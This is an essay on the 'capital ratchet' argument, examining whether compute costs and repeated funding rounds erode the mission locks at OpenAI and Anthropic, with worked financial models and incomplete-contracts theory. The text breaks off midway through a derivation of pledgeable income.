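# Do compute costs erode mission-locked governance at AI labs? The capital ratchet argument

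## The argument and the terms it uses

A few companies that build artificial intelligence have put limits on their own pursuit of profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board of the for-profit company. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the directors. Both companies have also relied heavily on outside investors, because training and running the most capable ("frontier") models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. The capital ratchet argument is that this reliance wears the protections away. It has four premises and a conclusion:

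1. Frontier development costs more than the lab earns.
2. The cost keeps growing, so the lab must go back to investors for larger and larger sums.
3. Investors who are free to refuse can ask for control, or for looser mission terms, in return for their money.
4. Investors do not give back what they have obtained.
5. Therefore the protections weaken over time.

The fourth premise is why the argument is named after a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. Without that premise, the argument would describe ordinary bargaining, in which terms move towards investors when the lab is short of cash and move back when it is not.

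OpenAI's own board has come close to endorsing the first three premises. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) explained why it wanted a new corporate structure. It had raised about $137 million in cash donations as a pure nonprofit, but by 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion, so it set up a for-profit arm and took on investors. Five years later it needed more than it had imagined, and it said investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." The company had just raised $6.6 billion, then the largest venture capital round in history, but Fortune (2024) reported that it still had to win over investors who may have stayed away because of its structure and its cap on their profits. The board was arguing for a change it wanted, so its post is good evidence of what OpenAI said investors required but weaker evidence of what any particular investor had demanded.

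An offer to a much smaller lab is a purer example of the third premise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that a prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open-source models, if it gave up its charitable status. The sum was over thirty times the lab's annual budget. Its head, Stella Biderman, could decline it because EleutherAI had stopped trying to build the largest models and could do its work without the money. The first premise is that a frontier lab cannot do its work without such funding.

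### Funding rounds and dilution

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. The cash goes to the company, not to the existing shareholders. Suppose a company worth $90 million has 90 shares and sells 10 new ones for $10 million. It then has 100 shares and is worth $100 million (the old business plus the new cash). The earlier shareholders' stake falls from 100% to 90%.

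This fall in percentage is called dilution. The earlier holders have not lost any money, since 90% of $100 million is still $90 million. But if each share carries one vote, they have lost some voting power. A second round on the same terms would leave them with 81%. After a seventh, they would hold about 48% and could no longer win a vote on their own.

The capital ratchet has little in common, beyond the metaphor, with the "full ratchet" clause found in some venture contracts. A full ratchet protects an investor against a fall in the share price. If an investor paid $10 a share and the company later sells shares at $5, the clause reprices the earlier investment at $5, so the investor ends up with twice as many shares, which dilutes holders who lack the clause. The capital ratchet concerns who governs the company, and it could operate through a long series of funding rounds even if the share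 price rose in every one.

### Control rights and cash-flow rights

An ordinary share combines two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the profits, dividends or proceeds of a sale. Control rights let the holder elect directors, vote on or veto major decisions, and amend the charter, the founding document that sets out what each class of share can do.

A company's charter can separate voting power from ownership. When Facebook went public, outside investors received shares with one vote each and the founders received shares with ten. Griffin (2025) points out in *Who should control AI?* that founders under that rule control the vote as long as they own more than 9.1% of the company. (If they own a fraction x of the shares, they outvote everyone else when 10x > 1 − x, which means x > 1/11.) At UPS, which uses the same ten-to-one ratio, employees own about 15% of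 the shares and cast 64% of the votes.

Extra votes per share slow the effect of dilution but don't stop it, and a founder whose stake falls to 9% has lost the majority. A charter can also fix the result no matter how many shares exist. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its Nasdaq listing, describes two classes of stock that work this way. One lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the directors. The other is a single share that gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither carries any right to profits. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report on the prospectus, adds that these votes do not depend on the holders' economic stake and will not shrink.

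So dilution alone does not weaken a protection of this kind, with one exception. Some charters let a stated fraction of shareholders abolish the arrangement, and each funding round then changes who holds the shares needed to do so. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported before the listing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

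### Mission locks

A mission lock is a legal arrangement that gives control of a company, or a veto over its decisions, to a body that must serve a stated purpose. That body can be a nonprofit, as at OpenAI. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Typically, only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

It can also be a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, a founder (the "settlor") hands property to trustees, who manage it for particular people, and those people can sue if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of particular people, so the settlor or a court must name someone who can sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, finds a weakness in how Anthropic's trust can be enforced. According to the company's legal advisers,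 the parties who can sue are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Stockholders might well sue trustees who damage the company, but it is hard to see why they would sue trustees for permitting something unsafe and profitable.

People often mention a third form alongside these, the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in October 2025. PBC status is not a mission lock in the sense above, because it gives no outside body a vote or a veto. It protects directors who choose the mission over profit, but those who choose profit face very few consequences. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that the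 form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate," and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over it. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, argues more bluntly that a PBC charter hardly binds a company to its mission once the mission becomes expensive.

If a lock is written into the charter and issuing new shares does not change it, the capital ratchet argument still needs an explanation of how the lock weakens. There are two possible explanations.

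The people who hold the lock may agree to loosen it. If a nonprofit's directors believe that their mission requires a lab at the frontier, and that the lab will fall behind without money that investors will not provide on current terms, even a sincere director might accept weaker control to keep the lab from becoming irrelevant. OpenAI's board reasoned along these lines in 2024. It proposed that the PBC control the business, but the nonprofit kept control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

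Alternatively, the formal power may remain but no longer have any practical effect. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Microsoft, venture investors and the company's own staff objected, and he returned within five days, although nobody had outvoted the board or amended a charter.

### Who has voiced the worry, and who has answered it

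"Capital ratchet" is a label for an argument that different people have made in parts. They don't all locate the pressure in the same place.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, comes closest to a full academic statement of the capital ratchet argument. It borrows the phrase "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments. They argue that a board that forgoes profit invites a takeover by someone who will pursue it, and that directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value. The chapter applies the idea to private AI labs, where it describes traditional shareholders as a "virtually nonexistent threat." It attributes the danger instead to "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers who hold large equity stakes and whose departure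 could cripple the company. This fits the capital ratchet only partly. Shortage of cash is still the root cause, since a startup that cannot pay in money pays in shares. But the leverage belongs to those who can withdraw labour or servers, and it need not grow with each funding round or involve a negotiation over terms.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a milder form of pressure. In a 2025 memo about taking money from Gulf states, he wrote that the investments would be "purely financial" and would bring no leverage, but he conceded that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give such investors "some soft power," according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. His concession deserves some weight because he was the person raising the money. It also shows how what the second premise describes can do harm by itself, because a lab that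 expects to need its investors again has a reason to keep them happy even if they have given up all their votes.

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, agrees that money shaped OpenAI's structure. He told Gioino that once the company needed funds, it got the best arrangement available under the constraints. As the capital ratchet argument would predict, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 settlement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing at a reasonable price. But Fried worries more about the harm that mission locks can do. He and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that self-appointed guardians of a mission can hurt both investors and the mission. Their precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried in 2021 to end sales by its Israeli licensee.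 The parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. One can therefore accept that locks weaken and still welcome it.

The labs reply that their mission locks still work. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the 2025 reorganization lets the company raise capital while the Foundation stays in control. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, acknowledges that the nonprofit kept approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. At Anthropic, Israel told nervous clients and investors in November 2023 that the same thing could not happen there, and Amodei credited the company's checks and balances.

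### The counterarguments and what each side predicts

Two general objections weaken the argument more than these assurances do. First, a lab whose revenue grows fast enough can pay for its own compute without having to concede anything. Second, when many investors want to buy into the same lab, it can choose among them, so the investors make the concessions.

Both have some evidence behind them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but also puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. On competition, *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes deal terms for sought-after AI companies as "radically shifting to favor founders over investors". Such terms may not last, since Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025) notes that founders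 have to keep earning board control and that mediocre results bring more ordinary terms in later rounds.

The revenue objection disputes the first premise. If it succeeds, governance stops eroding, but it doesn't imply that a lab recovers what it has already given up. The competition objection disputes the third premise and could succeed even for a lab that loses money every year.

If the capital ratchet is real, changes to control rights and mission terms should cluster around funding rounds, and the labs with the widest gap between spending and income should give up the most. Labs that don't need outside money should keep their protections. Above all, concessions should remain in place after a lab becomes rich. If the argument's critics are right, control rights should hold steady or grow stronger even as the original holders' percentages fall, and investors who dislike the mission lock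 should pay less instead of demanding its removal. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock in this way because the company is a public benefit corporation.

Bigger funding rounds and smaller percentages don't favor either side, since both expect them. Timing is suggestive but can mislead, because managers who want a looser structure for their own reasons may say that investors insisted on it. There are also changes that neither side predicts. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders, together with the employees, to overrule the trust. If he is right, a mission lock can loosen during a share sale and the power can go to people who were already running the company.

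## Whether revenue can catch up with compute spending

In 2025 the first premise held for both OpenAI and Anthropic, since each spent far more than it earned. The revenue objection is that once a lab's operations bring in more cash than it spends, it can buy the next year's compute with its retained earnings (the surplus it keeps). Whether a lab reaches that point depends less on the size of its compute bill than on whether its income grows faster than the bill.

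### When the gap closes

Let C be what a lab spends on compute in a year, and let R be its revenue that year minus all running costs other than compute, such as salaries and offices. The lab has to cover the funding gap, C − R, from savings, lenders or investors.

Now suppose that C multiplies by g every year and R multiplies by h. After t years the gap is C·gᵗ − R·hᵗ. It reaches zero when (h/g)ᵗ = C/R, which gives

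t = ln(C/R) / ln(h/g).

A lab that starts with a gap closes it only if h is greater than g. If the two rates are equal, R stays at the same fraction of C, and the gap in dollars grows as fast as the compute bill.

Take a lab that spends $60 billion on compute, has $30 billion to pay for it, and doubles its compute every year (C = 60, R = 30, g = 2). The table gives its funding gap in billions of dollars for three values of h.

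| Yearly growth of R | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 3 | 30 | 30 | surplus | surplus | 60 |
| h = 2.5 | 30 | 45 | 53 | 11 | 139 |
| h = 1.8 | 30 | 66 | 143 | 305 | no limit |

If the lab's income triples each year (h = 3), it needs $30 billion of outside funding in each of the first two years and then covers its own costs. If its income grows by 80% a year (h = 1.8), which would be extraordinary in most industries, it never covers them.

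The middle row matters most for the capital ratchet. That lab's revenue catches up after about three years, but first the lab needs more than twice as much outside money as the one in the top row, and asks for a larger sum in each of the first three years. A critic can therefore be right that revenue will eventually cover the cost, even if the lab first goes through several rounds of increasing need, as a defender of the argument would expect.

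If a lab has a surplus but its compute bill is growing faster than R, the same formula gives the time t until a gap opens.

The formula treats g and h as independent, which is a questionable simplification. A lab earns next year's revenue with models that it trains on this year's compute, so cutting g will probably lower h as well.

### Anthropic's losses and its cash

Anthropic's headline results appear to strongly support the first premise. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), citing the amended prospectus, reports that the company's revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Its net loss rose from $25.1 billion to $104.0 billion, about three times its revenue.

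Almost all of this loss was an accounting entry. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the fair value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid nobody. Anthropic's losses were enormous because investors valued the company much more highly than before. In the second quarter, it reported its first operating profit, $974 million, alongside a net loss of $66.3 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* attributes roughly $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025 to a similar charge.

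Other shareholders bear the cost of these charges through dilution when the notes turn into shares. The charges don't leave the company short of money for computers.

Operations account for only about $1.3 billion of the remaining $9.7 billion of the nine-month loss. The operating loss is a better guide to the funding gap because it excludes financing items, and it also allows a rough estimate of R. The figures for operating losses and compute spending come from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* for the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* for all of 2025, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) for the third quarter of 2026. The other columns follow by subtraction. All figures are in billions of dollars, and some don't add up exactly because of rounding.

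| Period | Revenue | Compute (C) | Other operating costs | R | Gap (C − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| All of 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 5.3 | −0.7 | 8.1 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

In 2025 Anthropic's revenue did not cover even its non-compute costs, so investors paid for all of its compute. A year later the gap had nearly closed. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, compute spending rose almost fourfold while revenue rose fourteenfold, so revenue growth (h) was far above compute growth (g).

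Anthropic did better still in cash terms, because some operating costs are not cash payments either. The third quarter included a $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme, and employees receive part of their pay in shares. Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" تسجل إيرادات بنحو 17 مليار دولار وخسائر تتجاوز 23 مليارًا* (2026) puts operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the nine months. Anthropic also told prospective investors that its free cash flow was positive, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. So far in 2026, the retained-earnings reply is therefore correct about Anthropic, because its customers paid for its compute.

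Anthropic broke even sooner than outsiders had expected. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (December 2025) reported that the company was on course to break even in two years.

Investors also had to cover less before then than the fundraising headlines suggest. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, a difference of $9.4 billion. Adding the $3.9 billion that Mowshowitz counts as positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 shows that the company had used about $13 billion of outside money by the end of 2025. Anthropic has raised far more since, but it could not have done without that money.

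In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute spending was 2.2 times its quarterly average for the first half, while its revenue was 2.1 times its average, so on this measure revenue had stopped catching up. Part of the reason may be temporary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected one or two more profitable quarters before the company returned to losses.

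### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Goldberg's doubts have a basis in Anthropic's contracts. By the end of September 2026, the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute. The payments run until 2045, so their schedule is more informative than the usual comparison of the total with a year's revenue or the cash in the bank. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030.

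The contracts imply compute spending of $69.8 billion over the twelve months, about 75% more than Anthropic's annual rate of $40 billion in the third quarter. R, excluding the donation charge, was running at an annual rate of about $46 billion. It would have to average about 50% more than this rate over the year to cover the compute spending, which requires growth of about 18% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so its growth can slow a good deal and the company can still pay these bills from its own operations.

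Much of the increase comes from one contract, in which Anthropic agreed to rent computers from SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The rent will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as the company's entire compute bill for the third quarter.

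The later years are harder to pay for. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the remaining $378 billion averages about $116 billion a year. If other costs keep taking about a third of revenue, Anthropic will need roughly $170 billion in annual revenue to cover this, two and a half times its pace in the third quarter. Timothy B. Lee similarly concludes in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks the company will pay easily if growth stays exponential but could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation.

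Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. That would cover its compute spending, with little to spare. A company selling shares has a reason to be optimistic, but Anthropic's earlier forecasts were too low. In November 2025 it was aiming for $70 billion of revenue in 2028, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was already running at $68 billion a year.

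Suppose growth stops, so that R stays at $46 billion a year, and the payments after the first year are evenly spread. The roughly $132 billion that Anthropic held in September 2026 would then last until about the spring of 2029. Adding the roughly $105 billion from its November listing and the private share sale alongside it would extend that to late 2030. So even on a fairly gloomy assumption, Anthropic is some years away from having to raise more money from investors.

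But R could fall if competition pushes prices down. The $895 billion also leaves out two deals with no fixed dollar amount, under which Anthropic plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD.

### OpenAI's wider gap

OpenAI has never published accounts in a securities filing, but the writer Ed Zitron reported its audited results for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* sets them out. OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13.07 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, most of which, as at Anthropic, arose outside operations. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, and the remaining costs alone exceeded revenue.

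The two labs had similar operating losses relative to revenue in 2025, at about $1.60 per dollar of revenue for OpenAI and about $1.75 for Anthropic. They diverged in 2026 because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster. In the second quarter, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion, about twice its quarterly average for 2025, while Anthropic took in $11.6 billion, ten times its own average. This difference between a high h and a moderate one shows up within a few quarters.

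More recent figures for OpenAI are mostly run rates, and one of them caused a good deal of confusion. In late September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion. A few weeks later the figure was almost $50 billion. OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of sales in the meantime. The accounts of what happened agree on that, but they disagree about where the larger number came from:

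- A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the difference arose mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears US$50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Anthropic counts sales that it makes through cloud partners such as Amazon and then pays those partners about 16% of the money. OpenAI leaves such sales out.
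- CNBC's source gave a similar explanation. In the version that Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) relays, the earlier number was $68 billion and included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships.
- Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* blames the investors. They had estimated a run rate of $40 billion for August, heard that revenue had grown by about 70%, and multiplied the two.

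The arithmetic gives the third account some support, because 40 times 1.7 is exactly the $68 billion that CNBC reported. But the account conflicts with Reuters' reporting that OpenAI itself had indicated the larger figure to investors, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. The answer makes little difference to the funding gap, C − R, because counting sales gross adds the partner's commission to both revenue and costs. The $50 billion figure is the safer guide to what OpenAI can pay, because the lab can't spend a commission that a partner keeps.

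The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times (2026), found that OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter blamed much of this on the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, especially since the previous model had produced a surge in sales, but they do show how heavily revenue depends on each release.

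OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its November revenue run rate. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

OpenAI replied that it had ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which allowed it to plan for the long term. That would cover the $115 billion OpenAI expected to burn by 2029, including $14 billion in 2026, according to a November 2025 report by DonanımHaber. But OpenAI was then aiming for $100 billion of revenue by 2027, and a year later its run rate was half that, so the burn figures are probably too low.

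OpenAI falls far short on the no-growth test that Anthropic comes close to passing. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and, unrealistically, it had no costs other than compute, it would have $200 billion of revenue over four years and $130 billion of savings with which to pay $750 billion, leaving it $420 billion short. Unless it can postpone or shrink its contracts, OpenAI needs very fast growth or a great deal more outside money, so the first premise still describes it well.

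### How fixed commitments turn a shortfall into a need for capital

An ordinary software company that misses its sales target can usually cut costs to match, but a lab with long-term compute contracts can cut little or nothing. Its customers mostly pay for what they use and can use less at any time, while its suppliers still expect the agreed amount.

Suppose a lab expects R to be 100 next year and signs a contract for 90 of compute, planning on a surplus of 10. If R comes in 20% lower, at 80, the lab has a gap of 10 and must raise money instead of funding itself. If the lab could have cut compute by 20% too, it would have paid 72 and kept a surplus of 8.

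Real contracts fall between these two cases. Observer reports that Anthropic owed about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion whether or not its customers used the capacity. If the same share applied to the lab in the example, the lab could reduce its payment to 72, and a gap would open only if R fell more than 28% short. But the lab would be giving up computers it had expected to need. The 80% also may not apply evenly to every year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports at least $265.6 billion of fixed or guaranteed minimum payments through June 2030, a period in which growth will matter a great deal.

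Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could strain its liquidity and make defaults under its financing agreements more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports a related warning that the company may need more financing "sooner than expected." Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warnings alone prove little. But the risk is real, and a few customers could trigger it by spending less, since the five largest provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

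A lab that tries to avoid the problem by committing to less compute may run short, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, when it used up its booked capacity and paid a premium for more. Chips and data centres take so long to arrange that a lab has to guess its demand a year or more ahead. It pays for idle machines if it guesses too high, and turns customers away or buys at short notice if it guesses too low. A lab can still run short if it guesses correctly, because some of Anthropic's suppliers are borrowing to buy the chips and may deliver late if their lenders back out.

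A lab can borrow to cover a gap between revenue and compute spending without selling shares. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Such lenders generally want repayment with interest and care little about having a vote on the lab's mission. But the lab must make its lease payments whatever its revenue. Borrowing therefore lets a lab avoid negotiating with shareholders now, but makes a later negotiation more likely if revenue falls short.

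A lab that raises money because it has missed its revenue target is also asking investors for it just after disappointing them. OpenAI's investors became more worried about its finances as its sales stalled, and the company had recently accepted a smaller round at a lower valuation than it had sought.

### Why a lab with a surplus may still raise money

Anthropic kept raising outside money while its operations were producing cash, contrary to the retained-earnings reply's assumption that a lab stops raising money once it can pay its own bills. Its cash and short-term investments grew from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.7 billion six months later. Operations supplied only a few billion of the increase. Anthropic took in over $100 billion from outside during those six months, and then sold shares to the public.

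Competition explains some of this. For example, a lab with R of 100 and a compute bill of 90 has a surplus of 10. If a rival with R of only 60 raises another 100 from investors and spends all 160 on compute, the first lab would need 60 more than its revenue to match it. In a race, the relevant C is the best-funded competitor's spending, so a lab can be profitable and still fall behind.

Anthropic's competitors are very well funded. It told investors it competes for compute with some of the world's largest technology companies, many of which own data centres and design their own chips. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that both companies were still seeking new funding for their data centres in the autumn of 2026. SpaceX, which now owns a rival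 lab, raised $85.7 billion in its own listing that June.

A profitable lab might also raise money because its shares are fetching a high price, or because it wants a reserve against the commitments described above. A funding round is therefore poor evidence that a lab's revenue doesn't cover its spending. This matters for the rest of the capital ratchet argument because a lab can turn down an unattractive offer if it is raising money to get ahead, but not if it is about to miss a payment to its suppliers.

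### Whether a lab could spend less

One objection is that a lab chooses to spend this much on compute. It could train smaller models, sign shorter contracts and grow only as fast as its revenue allows. On this view, the first premise describes an ambition more than a necessity.

Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, and the company could have committed to less. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has even argued that the whole industry should slow down. In a September 2026 essay quoted by Moran, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks if developers used the time for safety research.

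But he was talking about slowing down together. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its own models to build better ones. The company also conceded to investors that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than less cautious competitors' models.

The evidence suggests that falling behind would be expensive for a lab. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old, so a lab that skipped a generation would soon be selling products that few customers wanted. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The price of processing text fell by 97% from the end of 2024 to the autumn of 2026, according to Morningstar's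 data. A lab that slipped a few months behind would therefore be competing with cheap open models.

Data from Vercel, a platform for software developers, are consistent with customers paying well for the best models and very little for the rest. In August 2026 open models handled more than half of the text on the platform, but Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the money that customers spent there. This is only one platform, and its users are mostly programmers, who are Anthropic's best customers.

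The formula's simplification matters because a lab that lowers g to close its funding gap also lowers h, and if customers leave quickly enough, the gap could widen. A modest slowdown might well save more than it costs, especially for a lab with more customers than it can serve, but a large one could destroy the revenue that was supposed to make the lab independent.

The reply does suggest that a lab's dependence on investors starts with its compute contracts. A lab has the most freedom before it signs one, because afterwards it owes most of the money even if its directors change their minds about the pace of development. A board that wants to protect a mission from investors would therefore have to treat these contracts as governance decisions, and ask before signing how large a revenue shortfall would force the lab to raise money on someone else's terms.

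## How a funding round turns need into concessions

A lab that needs money can make its shares more attractive by loosening its mission lock, or it can keep the lock and sell the shares for less. The capital ratchet argument must include a reason why a lab would give up control instead of lowering its price.

### Keeping the lock at a lower share price

Suppose that after a funding round a lab will be worth 1,000 (in millions or billions of dollars) if it drops its mission lock and 900 if it keeps the lock. The lock lowers the lab's value because investors expect the body that holds it to turn down some profitable business, for example by delaying a model.

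The lab wants to raise 100. Investors who pay a fair price will want shares worth 100, which is 10% of the company without the lock (100/1,000) and 11.1% with it (100/900). These investors do equally well either way, so the earlier shareholders bear the whole cost of the lock. Their remaining stake is worth 800 with it instead of 900.

If the people who control the lab value the lock at more than 100, they will keep it and accept the lower price, even if the lab is desperate. A lab with only one willing investor will get a poor deal, but its controllers would still rather give up another 100 in shares than lose the lock, and the investor gains at least as much from the shares as from removing the lock. Bargaining power therefore determines how much the lab gives up, but not whether it gives up shares or control.

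The third premise needs more support than it first seems to. Investors who are free to refuse can ask for control, but they can also ask for a larger stake, and a lab that cares about its mission will offer the stake first. If the controllers value the lock at less than 100, they will give it up for a better price, but then they have traded away something they didn't much want, and they might have done so even in a year when the lab had plenty of cash.

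### When a lower price is not enough

This reasoning assumes that the lab can always sell more shares. Suppose it can sell at most 20% of the company, because founders and staff have to keep the rest. The table shows what happens as the lab tries to raise more money.

| Amount raised | Stake sold with the lock | Stake sold without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1% | 10% | The lab can keep the lock |
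| 180 | 20% | 18% | The lab can only just keep the lock |
| 190 | 21.1% | 19% | The lab must drop the lock or raise less |
| 210 | 23.3% | 21% | Dropping the lock is not enough |

To raise 190 with the lock in place, the lab would have to sell 21.1% of its shares, which it can't do. Without the lock it needs to sell only 19%.

More generally, let V be the lab's value without the lock, L the amount by which the lock reduces it, s the largest fraction the lab can sell, and I the amount it has to raise. The lab can keep the lock if

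I ≤ s(V − L).

It has to drop the lock if I is above that limit but no greater than sV. Here the limits are 180 and 200.

These conditions don't depend on how much the controllers value the lock. Even if it were worth 500 to them, five times what it costs everyone else, they would still lose it if the lab needed 190. They can't pay investors out of that 500, because it is the value they place on the lock's benefit to the mission, not money.

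Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, modeled a general version of this problem. An entrepreneur with no money of her own needs funds from a wealthy investor. She cares about profit and about other things the project gives her, while the investor cares only about profit. Their contract is "incomplete" because it can't specify every future decision, so it has to give someone what Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, calls a decision right, the right to pick from an allowed set of decisions.

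Who should control the company depends on how much outside money the project can support, as Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) explain in their study of venture capital contracts. If the project is very profitable, or the entrepreneur and investor rarely disagree, the entrepreneur should keep control. If the project can support less outside money, control should pass to the investor only when things go badly. If it can support very little, the investor should always have control. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the second of these results needs an extra condition.

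A mission is one of the "other things" an entrepreneur might care about. The model therefore supports the capital ratchet argument, but only for labs close to the limit of what they can raise. It also supports the critics, because it implies that a lab with good enough prospects raises the money it needs and keeps control.

### Pledgeable income

The 20% limit in the example comes from the lab's pledgeable income, not from company law. Pledgeable income is economists' term for the most that a company can credibly promise to new investors. It is smaller than the company's value because some of the people who create that value need a stake of their own.

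Jean Tirole's textbook *The Theory of Corporate Finance* derives the limit from the incentives of insiders. Suppose a project pays R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability p if the insiders work hard and p − d if they don't, and taking it easy is worth B to them. If the insiders receive w when the project succeeds, hard work raises their expected pay by d·w. They will work hard only if d·w is at least B, so they have to keep at least B/d. The investors' expected return can then be no more than

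pledgeable income = p(R − B/d).

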